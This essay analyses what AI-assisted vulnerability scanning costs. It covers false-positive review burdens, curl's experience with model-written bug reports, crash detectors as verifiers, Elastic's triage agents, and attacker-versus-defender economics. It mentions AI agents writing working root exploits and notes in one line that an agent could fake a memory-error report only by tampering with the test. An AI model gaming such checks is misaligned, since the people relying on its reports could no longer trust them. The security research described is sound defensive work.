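The number of repairs is small partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Anthropic also says that it probably doesn't count every repair. Companies that search their own code can move faster because they employ the people who can fix it. Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner for business customers.

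### A $315 scan and a $128,000 review

The most lopsided estimate comes from a May 2026 post, Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 simple instructions and had it scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast Security assumes 30 minutes of review per finding by an engineer who costs $72 an hour:

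3,560 × 0.5 × $72 = $128,160

This is about 400 times the cost of the scan, but it is a projection, because Contrast Security did not review all 3,560 findings. The company acknowledges that many are not worth reviewing. The model rated 1,000 of them as high-severity, and reviewing only those would cost $36,000.

Half an hour is a reasonable assumption for checking each flaw. Help Net Security reports that the researchers who found more than 300 flaws in WordPress plugins needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each one by hand. At $50 an hour, verification adds $25 to $50 to the $20 search cost. The scanning took 72 hours, but checking 300 flaws would take one person 150 to 300 hours.

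Contrast Security gives no cost per real finding for the large scan, but another of its tests allows a rough estimate. In that test, three models voted on 523 findings by Claude and confirmed 14.9%. Engineers found that half of those were false, which left about 7.5% of the 523 confirmed as real. If the same share of the large scan's 3,560 findings were real, each real one would have cost about $480, all but about $1 of that for review. The true figure could be lower, because the models left 57% of the 523 undecided and some of those were probably real.

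Its comparison of three scans on a smaller, 50,000-line application shows more about how to save money. The last two columns use the same cost of $36 per review.

| Scan | Tokens | Findings | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions, Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | 36 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Specialised agents, Sonnet 4.6 | $50 | 8 | $288 | $338 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.7 | $236 | 19 | $684 | $920 |

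The scan that cost the least in tokens had the highest total cost once human checking was included. It also missed the two clearest real flaws, which both of the other scans found. One flaw let users bypass a permission check, and the other let them open records that were not theirs. Here it was worth spending more on tokens to get fewer and better reports.

Contrast Security doubts that this works on large applications. Based on a partial run, it projects that the specialised agents would use $43,000 to $107,000 of tokens on the 1.8 million lines. That is 24 to 59 times what the $50 scan would cost if scaled up in proportion to the code. The simple scan cost only about three times what its $3 counterpart would cost if scaled up the same way, so the projection needs more support than the post gives.

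Repeated scans add to the cost of review. When Contrast Security ran the simple scan three times on the same 50,000 lines, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared in all three runs, and about half appeared in just one. A company that scans every week will keep getting new reports about unchanged code.

Contrast Security sells software that monitors applications while they run, and the post recommends this kind of monitoring, so the company benefits if scanning source code looks expensive. That is a reason to check the $128,000 calculation, which holds only for a buyer who chooses the noisiest scan and reads every finding. The post also credits AI scanners with finding permission flaws that older tools miss.

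### The maintainers of curl

Most maintainers receive scan results from strangers and do not choose which scans are run. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that Apple and many others build into their products, have described in detail the burden this puts on them.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg, who leads curl, gives a baseline from the early years of the project's bug bounty. The project had received 415 reports, confirmed 64 as security problems and paid more than $70,000, or about $1,100 per confirmed problem. Junk reports were usually easy to recognise.

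Then people began sending reports written by language models, which took longer to dismiss. In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. At $50 of review per report, the cost per real flaw would have risen from $300 to between $1,000 and $1,500. The senders paid none of this and could earn a bounty of $500 to $10,000. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

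The reports improved within weeks. After curl reopened its reporting page in March, the junk was gone and reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Daily.dev's summary of that post (2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about the same as in the early years. The cost per real flaw was therefore back to normal, but the total cost to the maintainers rose because there were many more reports.

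The dollar figures leave out some of the burden of checking reports. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest and work on other parts of the program. The reports also helped them, and by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. One, which they repaired in October, was only the third since 2021 that they rated high-severity.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

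| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These numbers help explain how Anthropic can find over 90% of its reports valid while maintainers are disappointed. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. At $50 a report, the review cost $55 per problem and $450 per vulnerability. The 11% is partly due to curl having recently become stricter about which minor flaws count as vulnerabilities. The model rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, so it had not exaggerated the severity.

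The work also continued after review. Many reports included a suggested fix, but someone usually still had to read a very long text and write the actual fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his post.

Involving an expert does not guarantee a much better ratio. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted one confirmed vulnerability among them at that point. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour week comes to $2,000 for that one flaw, although the maintainers may have confirmed others later.

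### When a program can do the checking

Human review may be almost unnecessary for some flaws. Many of the worst flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. AddressSanitizer, a free tool, adds checks that stop the program when such an error occurs and record where it happened. An agent can describe an error that never occurred, but it cannot make AddressSanitizer report one without tampering with the test.

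Carlini and colleagues write that the tool perfectly separates real memory errors from invented ones. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. The researchers also encountered no false reports in their search of FFmpeg.

In the worked example, a check of this kind that cost $1 per report would lower the cost per real finding from $300 to $55. But the check only establishes whether the error occurs. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker can reach it, whether it is a duplicate and how serious it is. Most of curl's 45 reports described real errors that were not vulnerabilities.

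A second agent can make part of that judgment, as one did in Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview. For the WordPress plugins, automatically trying each attack removed more than 80% of the false reports before anyone had to read them.

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) gives the most detailed costs. The software company received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. One of its agents reads each report, compares it with rules about the company's products and recommends what to do. A second agent challenges the recommendation, and if the claim seems plausible, the system tries the attack on a temporary machine. This costs about $2 per report, while an engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes.

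At Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour, 45 minutes of a person's time costs $54. At Elastic, a person still decides every case. If the agent's notes cut that decision to ten minutes, the total cost per report is $14, and the $300 in the worked example falls to $120.

The agent agreed with the engineers' earlier decisions on 85% of 764 old reports. However, Elastic rejects most reports, so an agent that rejected all of them would also agree with the engineers most of the time. Elastic had also adjusted the rules using its whole archive of 3,300 reports, so the agent may do worse on new ones. Engineers had accepted only 68% of the reports that the agent, after five rounds of adjustment, recommended accepting from a sample of 300.

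Contrast Security had much less success with AI reviewers. When Claude judged its own 523 findings, it confirmed 1.1% and left 73% undecided. Elastic's results are probably better because its agent has rules about what each product is supposed to do and can run the product to test a claim.

### Flaws that cause no crash

That knowledge matters most for logic flaws, in which a program runs as written but the code permits something it should not, such as logging in without a password. The program accesses no forbidden memory and does not crash, so AddressSanitizer has nothing to detect. Carlini and colleagues write that they do not have their near-perfect way of confirming the model's reports for these flaws.

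Testing for a logic flaw requires a statement of what the program is meant to do, which often nobody has written. Several of Elastic's products send requests to addresses that a user supplies. This would be a vulnerability in many programs, but Elastic designed these products to do it, so it is a flaw only if a user gets around a restriction. Steven Yu, one of the WordPress researchers, says that some cases need a person to decide whether a feature is intended or malicious, and that more training data will not change this. Automatic tests also fail when an attack requires a working payment account or a code sent by text message.

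### The same flaw costs an attacker and a defender different amounts

An attacker can skip most of this work, because an exploit that gives root access is enough to show that the flaw is real and serious enough to use. Carlini and colleagues say they are very confident in their Linux exploits, because running them gives root access, but less confident that they understand how the exploits work. A defender needs that understanding to write a repair, but an attacker doesn't. It also doesn't matter to an attacker whether the developers intended the behaviour the exploit uses.

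The attacker does have to pay for the exploit. Suppose an agent tries to write an exploit from each of the 100 reports, 20 of which describe real flaws, for another $20 in tokens per report, and succeeds with five. An attacker who needs one exploit and stops at the first success will try about 17 reports on average. At $30 each for the report and the attempt, that costs about $500.

The defender spends $6,000 on tokens and review. If each repair takes four hours at $50 an hour, the 20 repairs cost another $4,000. The total is $10,000, or $500 per flaw, the same as the attacker paid for one exploit. But the defender has to repair all 20 flaws, because an attacker needs only one and might find any that is left open.

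Whether the attacker or the defender pays more for a single flaw depends on the kind of flaw. For a memory error in a well-defended program, the defender can confirm the flaw with a crash detector at almost no cost, while an exploit can cost hundreds of dollars, as it did in *ExploitGym*. For a logic flaw in a web application, the exploit may be one simple request, and the attacker can see immediately that it worked, while the defender has to pay someone to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw.

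Writing exploits can also help defenders decide what to repair first. Mythos Preview's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw showed that a standard defence did not apply to it. Anthropic's researchers might otherwise have assumed from reading the code that the defence made the flaw harmless.

By mid-2026, attackers' lower checking costs had not led to an unusual number of attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. But the count covers only public flaws, and attackers have no reason to report the ones they find with agents.
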